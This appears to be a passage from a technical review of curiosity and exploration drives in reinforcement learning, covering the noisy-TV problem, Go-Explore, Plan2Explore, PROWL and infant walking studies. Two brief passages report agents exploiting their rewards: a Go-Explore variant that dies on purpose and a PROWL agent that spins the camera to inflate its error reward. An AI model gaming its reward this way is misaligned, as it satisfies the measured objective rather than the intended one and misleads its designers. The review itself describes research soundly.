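Suppose an agent can look at a lamp that is always on, which it records as 1, or at a TV that shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its world model starts by predicting 0 for both, and each look at an object moves the prediction for that object halfway to its true average, which is 1 for the lamp and 0.5 for the TV. If the prediction is $q$, the expected squared error is $(1-q)^2$ for the lamp and $0.25+(q-0.5)^2$ for the TV. Learning progress is the drop in this error from one look to the next.

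| Look | Lamp: error | TV: error | Lamp: progress | TV: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.188 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.188 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.266 | 0.047 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.251 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Over a hundred looks, an agent rewarded for prediction error gets about 1.3 from the lamp and 25.3 from the TV, and the TV gives it another 0.25 for every further look. An agent rewarded for learning progress can never get more than 1 in total from the lamp and 0.25 from the TV. After a few looks, it gets more reward by finding something else it can still learn. This resembles infants' preference for moderately surprising events.

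Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner built a robot's curiosity on this idea in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007). Their reward is

$$r^{\text{int}}_t=\bar e_{t-\tau}-\bar e_t$$

where $\bar e_t$ is the average recent error in similar situations and $\bar e_{t-\tau}$ the same average $\tau$ steps earlier. The averaging matters. A cheaper version, which also goes back to Schmidhuber, compares the error on a single observation before and after the model trains on it. Suppose the model already predicts 0.5 for the TV, the TV shows 1, and training moves the prediction to 0.55. The error on that observation falls from 0.25 to about 0.20, so the agent earns 0.05 although it has learned nothing. If the TV then shows 0, the prediction moves back down and the agent earns a reward again.

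### Separating noise from ignorance

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from what a curious agent should want to reduce, which is its model's total error on everything it has visited. Rechecking the whole history after every step would cost too much. But if early and late improvements count equally, the intermediate terms cancel, and each visit contributes the error at the time of the visit minus the error on the same transition at the end of training. The reward for a single step is then approximately

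$$r_t=e(s_t,a_t\mid\theta_t)-\mathbb{E}\bigl[e(s_t,a_t\mid\theta_\infty)\bigr]$$

where $e$ is the prediction error, $\theta_t$ the current model and $\theta_\infty$ the fully trained one. The subtracted term is the irreducible error, which no amount of training removes. It is 0 for the lamp and 0.25 for the TV, so after ten looks neither pays anything. What remains after the subtraction is the reducible error, which comes from the model's ignorance.

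The final error isn't available in advance, so Bhaskara and Wang train a second network, the critic, to estimate it. After each update of the world model, the critic learns to predict how much error is left on that transition. Learning how hard a transition is to predict is easier than learning to predict the transition itself. Schmidhuber's rewards are special cases in which the irreducible error is either assumed to be zero (plain prediction error) or estimated from one noisy measurement (single-step progress).

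The experiment used a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in the left half always shows the same pattern of 200 black and white pixels, and each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. The agent starts at the border, on the random side, and makes 35,000 moves. The table gives the world model's final error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs, and the share of the agent's late moves spent there.

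| Reward | Final error | Late moves in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| RND on the pixels | 6.84 | 1% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 59% |
| Single-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 43% |
| RND on the agent's position | 2.22 | 53% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 71% |
| The same, told the true noise level | 1.74 | 95% |

The critic's estimate of the noise on the random cells was within 5% of the true level by step 400, long before the world model had learned the patterns. Curiosity-Critic brought the error below 3 after 13,400 moves, compared with 21,700 for RND on the agent's position.

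Random movement beat four of the curiosity rewards. It helped that the grid has no walls and the agent starts next to the learnable half. In a maze, a random walk would do much worse. Time in the learnable half doesn't fully explain the ranking, because the counting agent spent more of its late moves there than the random agent did and still ended with more than twice the error. Bhaskara and Wang attribute that error to the time the counting agent kept spending on noisy cells, but the random agent spent even more time on them. The order of visits may matter, because the model trains only on the cell it has just seen and could overwrite what it learned elsewhere. The method has a clear advantage on this grid, but Bhaskara and Wang haven't yet tested it on Atari games or anything of that size.

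### Returning before exploring

Bonuses can fail even without noise. *Never Give Up* points out that once a state has lost its novelty, the bonus no longer draws the agent back, whatever might lie beyond. An agent in Montezuma's Revenge can use up the bonus in a corridor, leave by another door and never return to the unexplored end. Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues called this detachment in *Go-Explore* (2019). They also described derailment, in which an agent would gain from returning to a promising state, but its exploratory moves, which are often fatal in this game, stop it from getting there.

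The Go-Explore algorithm keeps an archive of the different states it has reached and how it reached them. It picks a state, returns to it without exploring on the way, explores from there, and adds any new states it finds to the archive. A second phase trains a policy to repeat the best routes reliably when the game includes some randomness. Go-Explore scored about 400,000 points. A later version, in *First return, then explore* (2020), beat the human world record of 1.2 million. The researchers first had to fix a bug in the test software, which counted passing a million points as losing a million.

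One variant plays its way back to the chosen state instead of reloading it. It learned to die on purpose, because losing a life didn't lower its score and was sometimes the quickest way past a hazard or back to a room's entrance. It then often reached the treasure room at the end of the level with no lives left, and another bug stopped it from going on. The researchers solved this by ending each of its games at the first death.

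### Sixty games instead of one

By then, researchers commonly tuned exploration methods on Montezuma's Revenge and reported progress there. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, asked whether the bonuses helped in other games. They added each bonus to Rainbow, a stronger successor to DQN, tuned it on Montezuma's Revenge, and trained it for 200 million frames on each of 60 Atari games. Seven of these had a reputation as hard to explore because their rewards are sparse. The average scores on those seven were:

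| Game | ε-greedy | Pseudo-counts | Pathak's prediction error | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 2,796 | 5,199 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,333 | 1,246 |
| Pitfall! | −5.3 | −6.5 | −35.9 | −1.8 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 26,364 | 19,422 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,470 | 1,684 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,556 | 1,555 |

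The bonuses made a large difference in the game used to tune them, but in the other six they made almost no difference or did harm. Across all 60 games, RND scored higher than ε-greedy in 25 and lower in 34, often by small margins. In the shooting game Chopper Command, it reduced the score from 12,578 to 2,675. Tuning two of the bonuses on five other games led to similar overall results. When Ali Taïga and colleagues extended training to a billion frames, the bonuses still gave no general advantage in the hard games.

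They suspect that Rainbow already provides some of the bonuses' benefit. It stores past transitions and trains more often on those it has most to learn from, so one lucky discovery can have a large effect even if the agent has no extra incentive to repeat it. Six of the games had been considered hard because DQN did badly at them, and Rainbow, a better learner, handled several of them with only random moves for exploration. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RND, though. The researchers used only its bonus and left out other techniques that had been critical to its original score, as they acknowledge in an earlier workshop paper, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019).

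Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, replied that the trouble lies in giving the bonus a fixed weight. They illustrate it with a small map that has a steady reward at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where objects change position in every game. The objects always look new, so an agent trained with RND tends to stay in the corridor and miss the reward. Their remedy is to train one policy with the bonus and another without it, and to require the curious policy to earn as much game reward as the other. The curious policy maximizes

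$$(1+\alpha)\,r^{\text{ext}}_t+r^{\text{int}}_t$$

and training raises $\alpha$ whenever that policy falls behind. On the map, $\alpha$ fell at first, which favoured exploration, and rose after the agent had found the reward.

Chen and colleagues tested 61 Atari games and estimated how likely a run with each method was to beat a run without a bonus. For RND with a fixed weight, the probability was 0.49, no better than chance, which agrees with the earlier result they were responding to. With the adjustable weight, it was 0.65, and on the games where RND already helped, the new method did about as well as RND or better. So bonuses can be useful beyond one game if their weight is reduced in time. A preliminary test with Pathak's bonus gave less consistent gains. Chen and colleagues also used a different learning algorithm from Rainbow, so their result doesn't show whether a learner that reuses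 its discoveries well still needs a bonus.

### Curiosity in vision-language agents

More recent agents often use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. Before acting, such an agent may write down what it sees, what it plans to do, and what it expects to happen, for example that a box will end up next to its target. *What You Think Is What You See* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) bases a curiosity reward on that written expectation.

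Their method, GLANCE, takes the model's internal state at the end of the written prediction, and a small network called the projector turns it into a vector $\hat y$ of image features. A slowly changing copy of the agent's vision network turns the next image into a vector $y$. The bonus is the squared distance between them after scaling both to length 1:

$$r^{\text{int}}=\beta\left\lVert\frac{\hat y}{\lVert\hat y\rVert}-\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}\right\rVert^2$$

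The curiosity reward is large when what the agent sees doesn't match what it predicted in words. This is Schmidhuber's prediction error, but with the agent's own reasoning as the world model.

Li and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on five kinds of task, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, finding objects in rooms, and controlling a robot arm. With sparse rewards, GLANCE raised the average score from 0.76 to 0.80 and success at Sokoban from 61% to 74%. With a coarser training method, GLANCE raised success on the robot tasks from 25% to 66%, but success at finding objects fell from 81% to 79%. An agent that also earned rewards from a language model judging its reasoning solved 79% of Sokoban puzzles. Without those rewards it solved 63%, and adding curiosity raised this to 67%, recovering about a quarter of the loss. Giving the curiosity bonus too much weight made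 the agent worse, as it did in the Atari games.

The bonus also tended to vanish early, because the projector soon learned to match the images. Li and colleagues therefore reset the projector to random weights whenever its error stops changing. The error then jumps, and success rates rose after the jumps. But the error jumps because the projector has lost its training, so for a while the agent is rewarded for errors that have little to do with its knowledge of the environment. The formula also doesn't subtract irreducible error. The frozen-lake puzzle in their tests would have been a natural place to test for the noisy-TV problem, but they switched off the slippery ice that makes moves unpredictable.

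### Finding reward without modelling the world

Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the RND bonus alone, without access to the score. These agents found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. In the best setting, four of the five runs reached a top score of 6,700. The agents were only looking for new screens, but they also scored points because the game rewards steps that lead to new rooms, such as taking a key and opening a door with it.

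*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) works out an extreme case of this. In its toy task, the agent has to reproduce a dictated sequence, and each correct answer takes it further, where it can collect more novelty. If each correct answer also earns a reward, adding a bonus of this kind, whatever its weight, provably doesn't change which policies are best. The bonus could still affect how quickly an agent finds them. In the corridor map of Chen and colleagues, by contrast, novelty and reward lie in opposite directions, so the bonus leads the agent away from the reward.

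The first level of Montezuma's Revenge contains four keys and six doors, and each key opens only one door. The last two doors block the way out, so the agent must save two keys for them and give up the points for opening two easier doors. The RND bonus was too small to outweigh those lost points, and the agents only rarely found this strategy by chance.

None of this requires a good world model. RND's predictor learns to reproduce meaningless numbers from the current screen, and it doesn't take the agent's action as an input. Go-Explore keeps an archive of routes that worked, and it can beat every human player without predicting what would happen one step off those routes. The theorem by Richens and colleagues doesn't apply either, because a high score in one game is a single goal. By contrast, the agent in Bhaskara and Wang's grid learned an accurate model of the half that could be learned,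 but it had no task reward to find.

A curious agent's experience may still be excellent training data for a world model, since it covers rooms that a random player never sees. Game scores can't confirm this, so researchers need to directly compare the world models that different exploration drives produce.

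## Twenty-four exploration drives compared by the world models they build

Researchers can use a two-stage experiment to compare what different exploration drives teach an agent. The agent first explores without a task, then the researchers give it a reward function and measure how well it does. In the strictest version, called a zero-shot test, the agent gets no practice at the task, so its policy can come only from the world model and the records it built while exploring.

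### Going where the predictions disagree

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, designed an agent for this test and called it Plan2Explore. Its world model compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how actions change it. Five small networks, together called an ensemble, also predict features of the next image. They start from different random weights and see the data in a different order, so their guesses differ on anything unfamiliar. The agent repeats four steps:

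1. It trains the world model and the ensemble on all its experience so far.
2. It uses the world model to generate imagined sequences of states and actions, and scores each step by how much the five predictions disagree.
3. It trains an exploration policy on these sequences to reach high scores.
4. It runs this policy in the real environment and adds the results to its data.

The disagreement is the variance of the predictions $\mu_k$ around their mean $\bar\mu$, a reward that *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) had introduced for agents that don't plan:

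$$D(s,a)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(\mu_k(s,a)-\bar\mu(s,a)\bigr)^2$$

Suppose the five networks predict 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 for what lies behind an unopened door. Their disagreement is 10. After a few visits they predict 3.9, 4, 4, 4 and 4.1, and the disagreement drops to 0.005. For the noisy TV, all five learn to predict the average, 0.5, so their disagreement falls to zero even though each prediction is still wrong every time.

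Sekar and colleagues derive this reward from information gain, the amount that an observation $h$ is expected to reveal about the right parameters $w$ of the model:

$$I(h;w\mid s,a)=H(h\mid s,a)-H(h\mid w,s,a)$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the next observation. The second is the noise that would remain if the parameters were known. The difference is the uncertainty the agent can reduce by learning, which Bhaskara and Wang's critic is also meant to isolate. The ensemble only approximates this difference, since five networks trained on the same data can all make the same wrong prediction.

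The agent computes disagreement on imagined futures, so it can head for places it has never been. Most earlier curious agents computed a place's novelty only after reaching it, when the place was already less novel. A version of Plan2Explore that could look only one step beyond its recorded experience did worse.

When a task arrives, the agent uses the reward function to label its stored experience, learns to predict rewards from latent states, and trains a task policy entirely in imagination. On a standard set of 20 simulated control tasks, Plan2Explore nearly matched Dreamer, a similar agent that had received the task's rewards throughout. Sekar and colleagues also trained Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run forward, then tested its world model on running backward and flipping in either direction. Dreamer did about as badly on these new tasks as an agent that had explored at random,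 while Plan2Explore did well on all four tasks. Dreamer had collected data suited to running forward, much as the courier recordings covered only the corridor.

### What the theory guarantees

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much exploration is enough when the task is still unknown. Their agent lives in a world with $S$ states and $A$ actions, where each episode lasts $H$ steps. It explores without seeing any rewards. Afterwards someone chooses a reward function, perhaps with the intention of exposing gaps in the data, and the agent must compute a policy from its records alone. Jin and colleagues prove that their algorithm very probably gets within $\epsilon$ of the best possible return for every reward function anyone could choose, after a number of episodes that grows roughly as

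$$\frac{H^5S^2A}{\epsilon^2}$$

The algorithm invents its own tasks. For each state and each time step, it sets up a reward of 1 for being there and 0 for everything else, and learns policies that get there. It then collects data by running these policies at random. Let $P^\pi_h(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and $\mu_h(s,a)$ the corresponding share of the data. For every state that some policy can reach with more than a tiny probability,

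$$\max_{\pi,a}\frac{P^\pi_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}\le 2SAH$$

This is essentially the mismatch that Ross and Bagnell defined, but bounded for all policies at once. With 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the bound is 1,600. If some policy takes a given action in a given state half the time, then at least one recorded episode in 3,200 will contain it on average. The algorithm may neglect states that no policy can reliably reach, because they barely affect the expected return. That holds only because the theory limits rewards to between 0 and 1 per step; without that limit, a rare state with a huge penalty could matter.

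An agent that knows its reward function in advance needs a number of episodes proportional to $S$, but Jin and colleagues prove that any algorithm with their guarantee needs a number proportional to $S^2$. In a world of 1,000 states, an agent that doesn't know its task can therefore need about 1,000 times as many episodes. This is because an agent with a known reward only has to estimate how good the next state will be on average, while one that must be ready for any reward has to learn the probability of each possible next state. An agent that only has to prepare for $N$ reward functions needs far fewer episodes. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an algorithm for this case that replaces the extra factor of $S$ with $\log N$, which is about 7 for 1,000 tasks.

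These results apply to worlds whose states the agent can list, and an agent that sees through a camera can't list them. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for Plan2Explore, so the drives have to be compared by experiment.

### Curiosity, entropy and competency

Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such experiment in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*. They built 24 drives into DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, and let each drive affect the world model only through the experience it collected. Differences between the models therefore reflect differences in that experience.

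Nine of the drives, including random network distillation and ensemble disagreement, belong to the curiosity family, which rewards prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress. Four entropy drives reward the agent for reaching states unlike those it has visited, for example by measuring the distance to the most similar states in memory. They encourage broad coverage even where the world model has nothing left to learn. The remaining eleven, the competency drives, reward the agent for reliably producing different effects on the world. In a typical one, the agent draws a random number, chooses its actions based on it, and earns a reward if a classifier can tell from the resulting states which number it drew, so always standing still earns nothing.

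Keller and colleagues also compared three ways of learning the latent state. One trains the world model to reconstruct the current observation, another to predict features of the next observation, and the third to match features of the current observation while discouraging redundancy among them.

On 25 simulated control tasks, where the agents sensed mostly their own joints, several curiosity drives produced agents that matched a task-trained agent after a million steps of exploration and no task practice. The second test, Craftax, was harder. It is a survival game in which players gather materials, craft tools, and earn rewards for achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. After exploring the game from images for 5 million steps, the best agent reached 51% of the task-trained reference agent's score. Many entropy and competency drives that had beaten random exploration on the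 control tasks gave no benefit in Craftax.

Curiosity was the strongest family overall, and it worked best with a model that reconstructs its observations. Keller and colleagues ranked all 24 drives in six settings and rescaled the ranks to run from 0 to 100. The best four curiosity drives averaged 83, the four entropy drives 65, and the best four competency drives 53. This comparison puts entropy at a disadvantage, because its average includes all its drives, while the curiosity average leaves out the five weakest and the competency average the seven weakest. The competency drives were also at a disadvantage, because they teach an agent skills as well as collecting data, and the test discarded the skills.

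Drives varied a lot within each family. The next table shows how much pretraining improved agents' scores after a fixed amount of task practice, as a percentage of the task-trained agent's score, averaged over nine settings. It covers the drives that Keller and colleagues grouped to see whether refinements help.

| Drive | Family | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prediction error | Curiosity | 17.7% |
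| Prediction error on Pathak's learned features | Curiosity | 12.8% |
| Distance between learned embeddings of present and future states | Curiosity | 0.8% |
| Ensemble disagreement | Curiosity | 19.8% |
| Disagreement between probabilistic predictions | Curiosity | 18.0% |
| Conditional information gain | Curiosity | 10.7% |
| Random network distillation | Curiosity | 20.1% |
| Never Give Up | Curiosity | 23.8% |
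| Distance to stored neighbours | Entropy | −1.7% |
| The same idea with learned prototypes (Proto-RL) | Entropy | 25.8% |

The simplest versions of prediction error and disagreement beat the more elaborate ones. An entropy drive has the highest figure in the table, so the family result is a poor guide to choosing a single drive. Small differences are also hard to interpret because the implementations use different settings and often depart from the original methods.

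Exploration also left gaps in the world models. In a simulated kitchen, one drive produced a model good enough to open the microwave every time, but no drive produced one good enough to open the hinged cabinet. Only Proto-RL ever succeeded with the bottom burner, in 20% of attempts.

### Five million steps to save two and a half million

The most striking result came from Craftax when agents were allowed to practise. Keller and colleagues kept each agent's world model and stored experience but replaced its task policy, value function and reward predictor with untrained ones. Each agent then practised the game for 500,000 steps, during which its world model could keep learning. The best agent had explored with Never Give Up, which multiplies novelty within an episode by novelty over the agent's lifetime. It scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. The agent that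 started from scratch needed about 3.11 million steps, 6.2 times as many, to reach the same score.

That ratio leaves out the 5 million steps of exploration, as Keller and colleagues note in an appendix. With those steps included, the pretrained agent used 5.5 million steps to reach a level that the other agent reached in 3.11 million, so skipping the exploration would have taken fewer steps for a single task.

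If the agent could reuse its world model, and each later task in the same world saved as much practice as the first, $k$ tasks would take $5+0.5k$ million steps with exploration and $3.11k$ million without it. Exploration would then take slightly fewer steps for two tasks (6.0 million against 6.2 million) and far fewer for ten (10 million against 31 million). But Keller and colleagues tested only one reward function in Craftax, so the equal savings are an assumption. Exploration could also be worthwhile for a single task if a step of exploration costs less than about 52% as much as a step of task practice. This might be true of a robot that can explore unattended but needs a person to supervise or score its work.

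The figure of 3.11 million is approximate. The pretrained agent's score comes from tests in which it always took its preferred action, while the other agent's learning curve comes from runs in which it chose actions partly at random. If the randomness lowered the other agent's scores, the comparison overstates the saving.

Keller and colleagues suggest that Never Give Up did well because Craftax rewards long chains of achievements, and the drive's two kinds of novelty supplement the world model's memory. But in their version, the short-term part compares states only within a single imagined sequence of 15 steps. That seems too short to track a chain that runs from gathering wood to making a stone pickaxe, so the drive may have helped for some other reason.

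### When practice in imagination does harm

An agent can also practise without taking real steps, by training its task policy on more imagined sequences. Keller and colleagues compared 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 of these policy updates before real practice began. For a simulated walker that sees through a camera, more imagined practice improved performance both before and after real practice. In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates raised the initial score but lowered the score after real practice. Going to 500,000 updates did not raise the initial score further and made the later score much worse.

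They think this happened because the Craftax model was accurate about familiar situations but poor on the transitions needed for further progress. For example, an agent may have often collected wood while exploring but hardly ever found iron. Its world model then predicts wood-gathering well and predicts little value in searching for iron. After a little imagined practice, the policy favours wood but still tries other things, and after a lot, it gathers wood almost every time. When real practice starts, it collects more data about wood, so the model's error about iron is not corrected, as in the hot stove effect.

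The walker avoids this because its model is accurate about most of what it needs for running. Keller and colleagues didn't test their explanation directly. The agents with 500,000 updates also kept the task policies trained alongside the world model during exploration, while the others started with new ones.

### Paying once for each discovery

Plan2Explore scores every imagined step separately, so a plan can earn the full reward repeatedly for the same uncertainty. An agent unsure about one junction in a maze might plan to spend all 15 steps there. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) corrects this with conditional information gain, which rewards each step only for information the earlier steps wouldn't already reveal.

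Let $K_{jt}$ measure how far the ensemble disagrees in the same way at steps $j$ and $t$, and let $c$ be the noise level. The reward for the second step of a plan is

$$r_2=\log\left(K_{22}+c-\frac{K_{12}^2}{K_{11}+c}\right)$$

Suppose the disagreement is 1 at both steps and the noise level is 0.1. If the two steps probe unrelated gaps in the model, $K_{12}$ is 0 and the reward for the second step is $\log 1.1$, or about 0.10. If they probe the same gap, $K_{12}$ is 1 and the reward falls to about −1.66. Plan2Explore would give the second step a reward of 1 in both cases.

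Joseph and colleagues tested the new drive on 12 tasks, five of which had a noisy TV that changed with the agent's actions. The new drive had the best average over all tasks, and in a maze of many rooms it completed about ten times as many episodes as Plan2Explore. In the gridworlds with a noisy TV, only these two drives still completed a meaningful number of episodes, while random network distillation and Pathak's prediction error dropped to almost none. Without the TV, an entropy drive completed about twice as many episodes as the new drive in one maze. In an easy scene with few configurations, Plan2Explore covered everything sooner than the new drive.

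Differences between the two studies may explain why conditional information gain trails plain disagreement by nine percentage points in Keller and colleagues' table. Keller and colleagues used their own adaptation of conditional information gain and didn't describe any tests with a noisy TV. They also measured how well an agent later learned a task, while Joseph and colleagues measured how much it reached while exploring. An agent that reaches more doesn't necessarily build a more useful model.

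### Choosing what to remember

Even the right experience does little for an agent that rarely trains on it. Stanford researchers put a mouse in an empty box and a simulated agent in an empty arena, then added a red ball to each. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Agents that "Self-Reflect" Perform Better in Changing Environments* (2023), the mouse soon approached the ball, while the agent seemed not to notice it.

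In *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues, 2023), a Plan2Explore agent spent 500,000 steps in an empty arena before a ball appeared. It then took ten times as long to touch the ball as an agent that had the ball from the start. Even after the agent had seen the ball for tens of thousands of steps, its world model couldn't represent it. The researchers traced the problem to the agent's training on memories drawn uniformly at random, most of which showed the empty arena.

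Curious Replay leaves the exploration reward alone and changes which memories the agent trains on. Each memory $i$ gets a priority

$$p_i=c\,\beta^{v_i}+(|\mathcal L_i|+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}$$

where $v_i$ counts how often the agent has already trained on it and $\mathcal L_i$ is the world model's error on it. Kauvar and colleagues set $c$ to 10,000 and $\beta$ to 0.7, so the first term shrinks to about 282 at a count of 10 and to 8 at a count of 20. New memories therefore get a burst of training, after which the agent returns mainly to those it still predicts badly.

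With this change, the agent made its fifth contact with the ball within 50,000 steps, more than six times sooner than without it. In Crafter, the game on which Craftax is based, DreamerV3's score rose from 14.5 to 19.4; people score about 50. (This score combines success rates for the achievements and isn't comparable with the 15.8 above.) With only the first term, the score was 16.2, and with only the second, it was 17.3. On 20 control tasks where nothing changes, the average score fell only slightly, from 740 to 735. Curious Replay thus helps most when something new appears, either because the environment changes or because the agent's progress opens up another part of it.

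### Exploration data for game simulators

Some world models generate video of a game in response to a player's actions, and people judge them by whether the picture looks right and the controls work. Savov, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments*, first trained such a model on random play in many platform games. They then trained an agent to seek out whatever the model was most uncertain about in one game. They compared training the model further on that agent's recordings with training it further on random play.

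They tested both models on recordings from agents that had learned to play well. To measure control, they compared each real frame with the model's output for the true action and for a random one. A larger gap means the model follows actions more closely. When the models generated whole clips frame by frame, exploration data widened this gap from 1.24 to 2.09 in *Adventure Island II*, from 0.57 to 0.76 in *Super Mario Bros.* and from 0.69 to 2.06 in *Smurfs*. In the first two games, 19 people also rated the resulting clips closer to real footage.

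The exploring agent learned to move forward and get past obstacles, so it recorded scenes that a random player seldom reaches. Its reward was the spread of a single model's predictions, not finishing levels. Unlike an ensemble, a single model can't distinguish what it hasn't learned from noise, so this reward might work less well in a game with a lot of random motion.

### Hunting for the model's mistakes

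A more aggressive approach rewards the agent for the model's errors themselves. *PROWL* (Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) does this in the building game Minecraft with a video model of 1.3 billion parameters. The agent acts in the real game while the model predicts the result, and the agent gets more reward the further the prediction is from what happens. The world model then trains on a mixture of these failures and human recordings. A buffer keeps bringing back failures that the model hasn't yet learned to predict.

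The agent could make the model fail with behaviour that nobody would ever use, so Güzel and colleagues added a penalty for straying from a policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that imitates human players. The agent maximizes

$$\mathbb E[\text{error score}]-c_{\text{KL}}\,\mathbb E\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\bigr]$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's action probabilities have moved from the reference. With a weak penalty of 0.5, the agent took to whipping the camera around, about twice as fast as the agents with stronger penalties. This isn't the noisy-TV problem, since the model could in principle learn to predict a spinning view. But learning it used up capacity that the model needed elsewhere, and the buffer stayed full of large errors.

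With penalties of 1.0 and above, the agents found more useful failures. *Introducing PROWL* (Hawke, 2026), written for Odyssey, the company behind the work, describes one. The agent learned to turn 180 degrees and dash away, a manoeuvre missing from the human recordings, and the original model's picture collapsed halfway through the turn.

To measure what searching for errors added, Güzel and colleagues trained another model for just as long on data from the human-like policy. They tested all the models on human play in three tasks that weren't in the training data. On the tenth of clips where the original model did worst, the error in predicted motion fell from 37.1 to 31.6 with the human-like data and to 29.4 with PROWL. More than two-thirds of PROWL's improvement therefore came from extra training on ordinary behaviour. Searching for errors helped more on 27 action combinations absent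 from both the human recordings and the human-like policy's data, where PROWL's motion error was 9% lower than the other model's. Güzel and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The penalty also limits what the agent can discover. At a penalty of 1.5, the agent found fewer new combinations of actions than at 1.0, though the model trained on its failures stayed fairly accurate in longer predictions. Setting the penalty means deciding which of the model's mistakes are worth correcting, and the error score alone isn't enough to decide that.

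## Infants at play

Young children explore without anyone designing a reward for it, unlike the agents in Craftax and Minecraft, whose designers rewarded them for exploring. Psychologists have measured how often children fail, what they choose to examine and what they learn. Researchers have proposed several of the same drives for children and machines, so experiments with children can also help test the formulas for curiosity.

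### Seventeen falls an hour

For *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), Karen Adolph and colleagues filmed infants aged 12 to 19 months at free play. The infants averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. The Daily Mail's *Mini marathons* reports a sample of more than 130 infants in a laboratory playroom and another 15 at home, with daily totals of 14,208 steps and 102 falls. Those totals are exactly six times the hourly averages, so they seem to be based on six hours of activity a day.

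At first, infants who switch from crawling to walking fall more. *The Costs and Benefits of Development* (Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda, 2014) reports that experienced crawlers aged 12 months fell 17 times an hour, while new walkers of the same age fell 32 times. But the walkers also covered 297 metres an hour, compared with 100 for the crawlers. That is about 11 falls per 100 metres for walkers and 17 for crawlers, and the difference in falls between the groups disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how much and how far the infants moved. The walkers also saw more of the room and carried objects far more often, so their experience covered a wider range of situations.

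Infants' experience as crawlers didn't protect them when they began to walk. Experienced crawlers can tell safe slopes from risky ones to within 2 degrees, and safe drops from risky ones to within a centimetre. New walkers stepped over the edge of a 50-degree slope on 75% of trials and over a 90-centimetre drop on 50%, and an experimenter had to catch them. When researchers placed new walkers on their hands and knees at the top of a steep slope, about half the time the infants stood up, walked over the edge and fell. As crawlers, they had apparently learned what happens when they crawl down a slope, which was little help in predicting what happens when they walk down it.

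Most falls have almost no consequences for an infant. Ossmy, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Walking and falling*, build on an earlier study in which two of them examined 563 falls by 138 infants in a playroom. The infants fussed after 4% of these falls, and caregivers showed concern after 8%. The infants were playing again within seconds, moved as much as before, and didn't avoid the objects or places involved. Because infants are short, light and slow, a fall releases 18 times less energy than it would at an adult's size and speed. In *250 falls, no tears*, Brouk describes a similar experience that Purdue University researchers had with 13-month-olds.

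Infants can learn to avoid a place where they fall. In *Learning From Falling* (2006), adults and children aged 15 to 39 months walked into a foam pit that had distinctive visual markings. Every age group of children needed several trials to learn to avoid it, though more of the older children learned from a single fall. The pit caused all of those falls, but in ordinary play infants mostly fall because their legs give way, they lose their balance or they trip over their own feet. Ossmy and colleagues argue that infants who blamed the place for such falls would never want to walk. A learner must attribute a failure to its actual cause, as in the example of the courier with a flat battery on the ramp.

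To test whether a low penalty for falling helps, the researchers used a simulated robot, 57 centimetres tall, that could start learning afresh under each penalty. They combined the walking paths of 75 infants into five one-hour courses. An algorithm tuned 24 settings of the robot's gait, such as how high it lifted its feet. The robot earned reward for distance covered towards each destination and lost some for each fall. The standard penalty was 5, and the researchers also tried 0, 2.5, 10 and 500.

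Over 12,500 simulations, robots trained with no penalty for falling walked farthest and best, and those trained with the largest penalty did worst. This was true on the course they had trained on and on the other four, where the penalty made more difference. The score for walking quality subtracted the standard penalty for each fall, yet robots trained without it still scored higher.

Even with zero penalty, a robot that fell lost time and therefore some of its reward. The experiment thus shows that punishment beyond this loss did harm. A heavy penalty probably pushed the algorithm towards cautious gaits too early, as in the hot stove effect. Ossmy and colleagues suggest that mild falls keep infants motivated to practise, but that can't explain the robot's results, because the robot followed the same course whatever the penalty.

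### A toy that rolls through a wall

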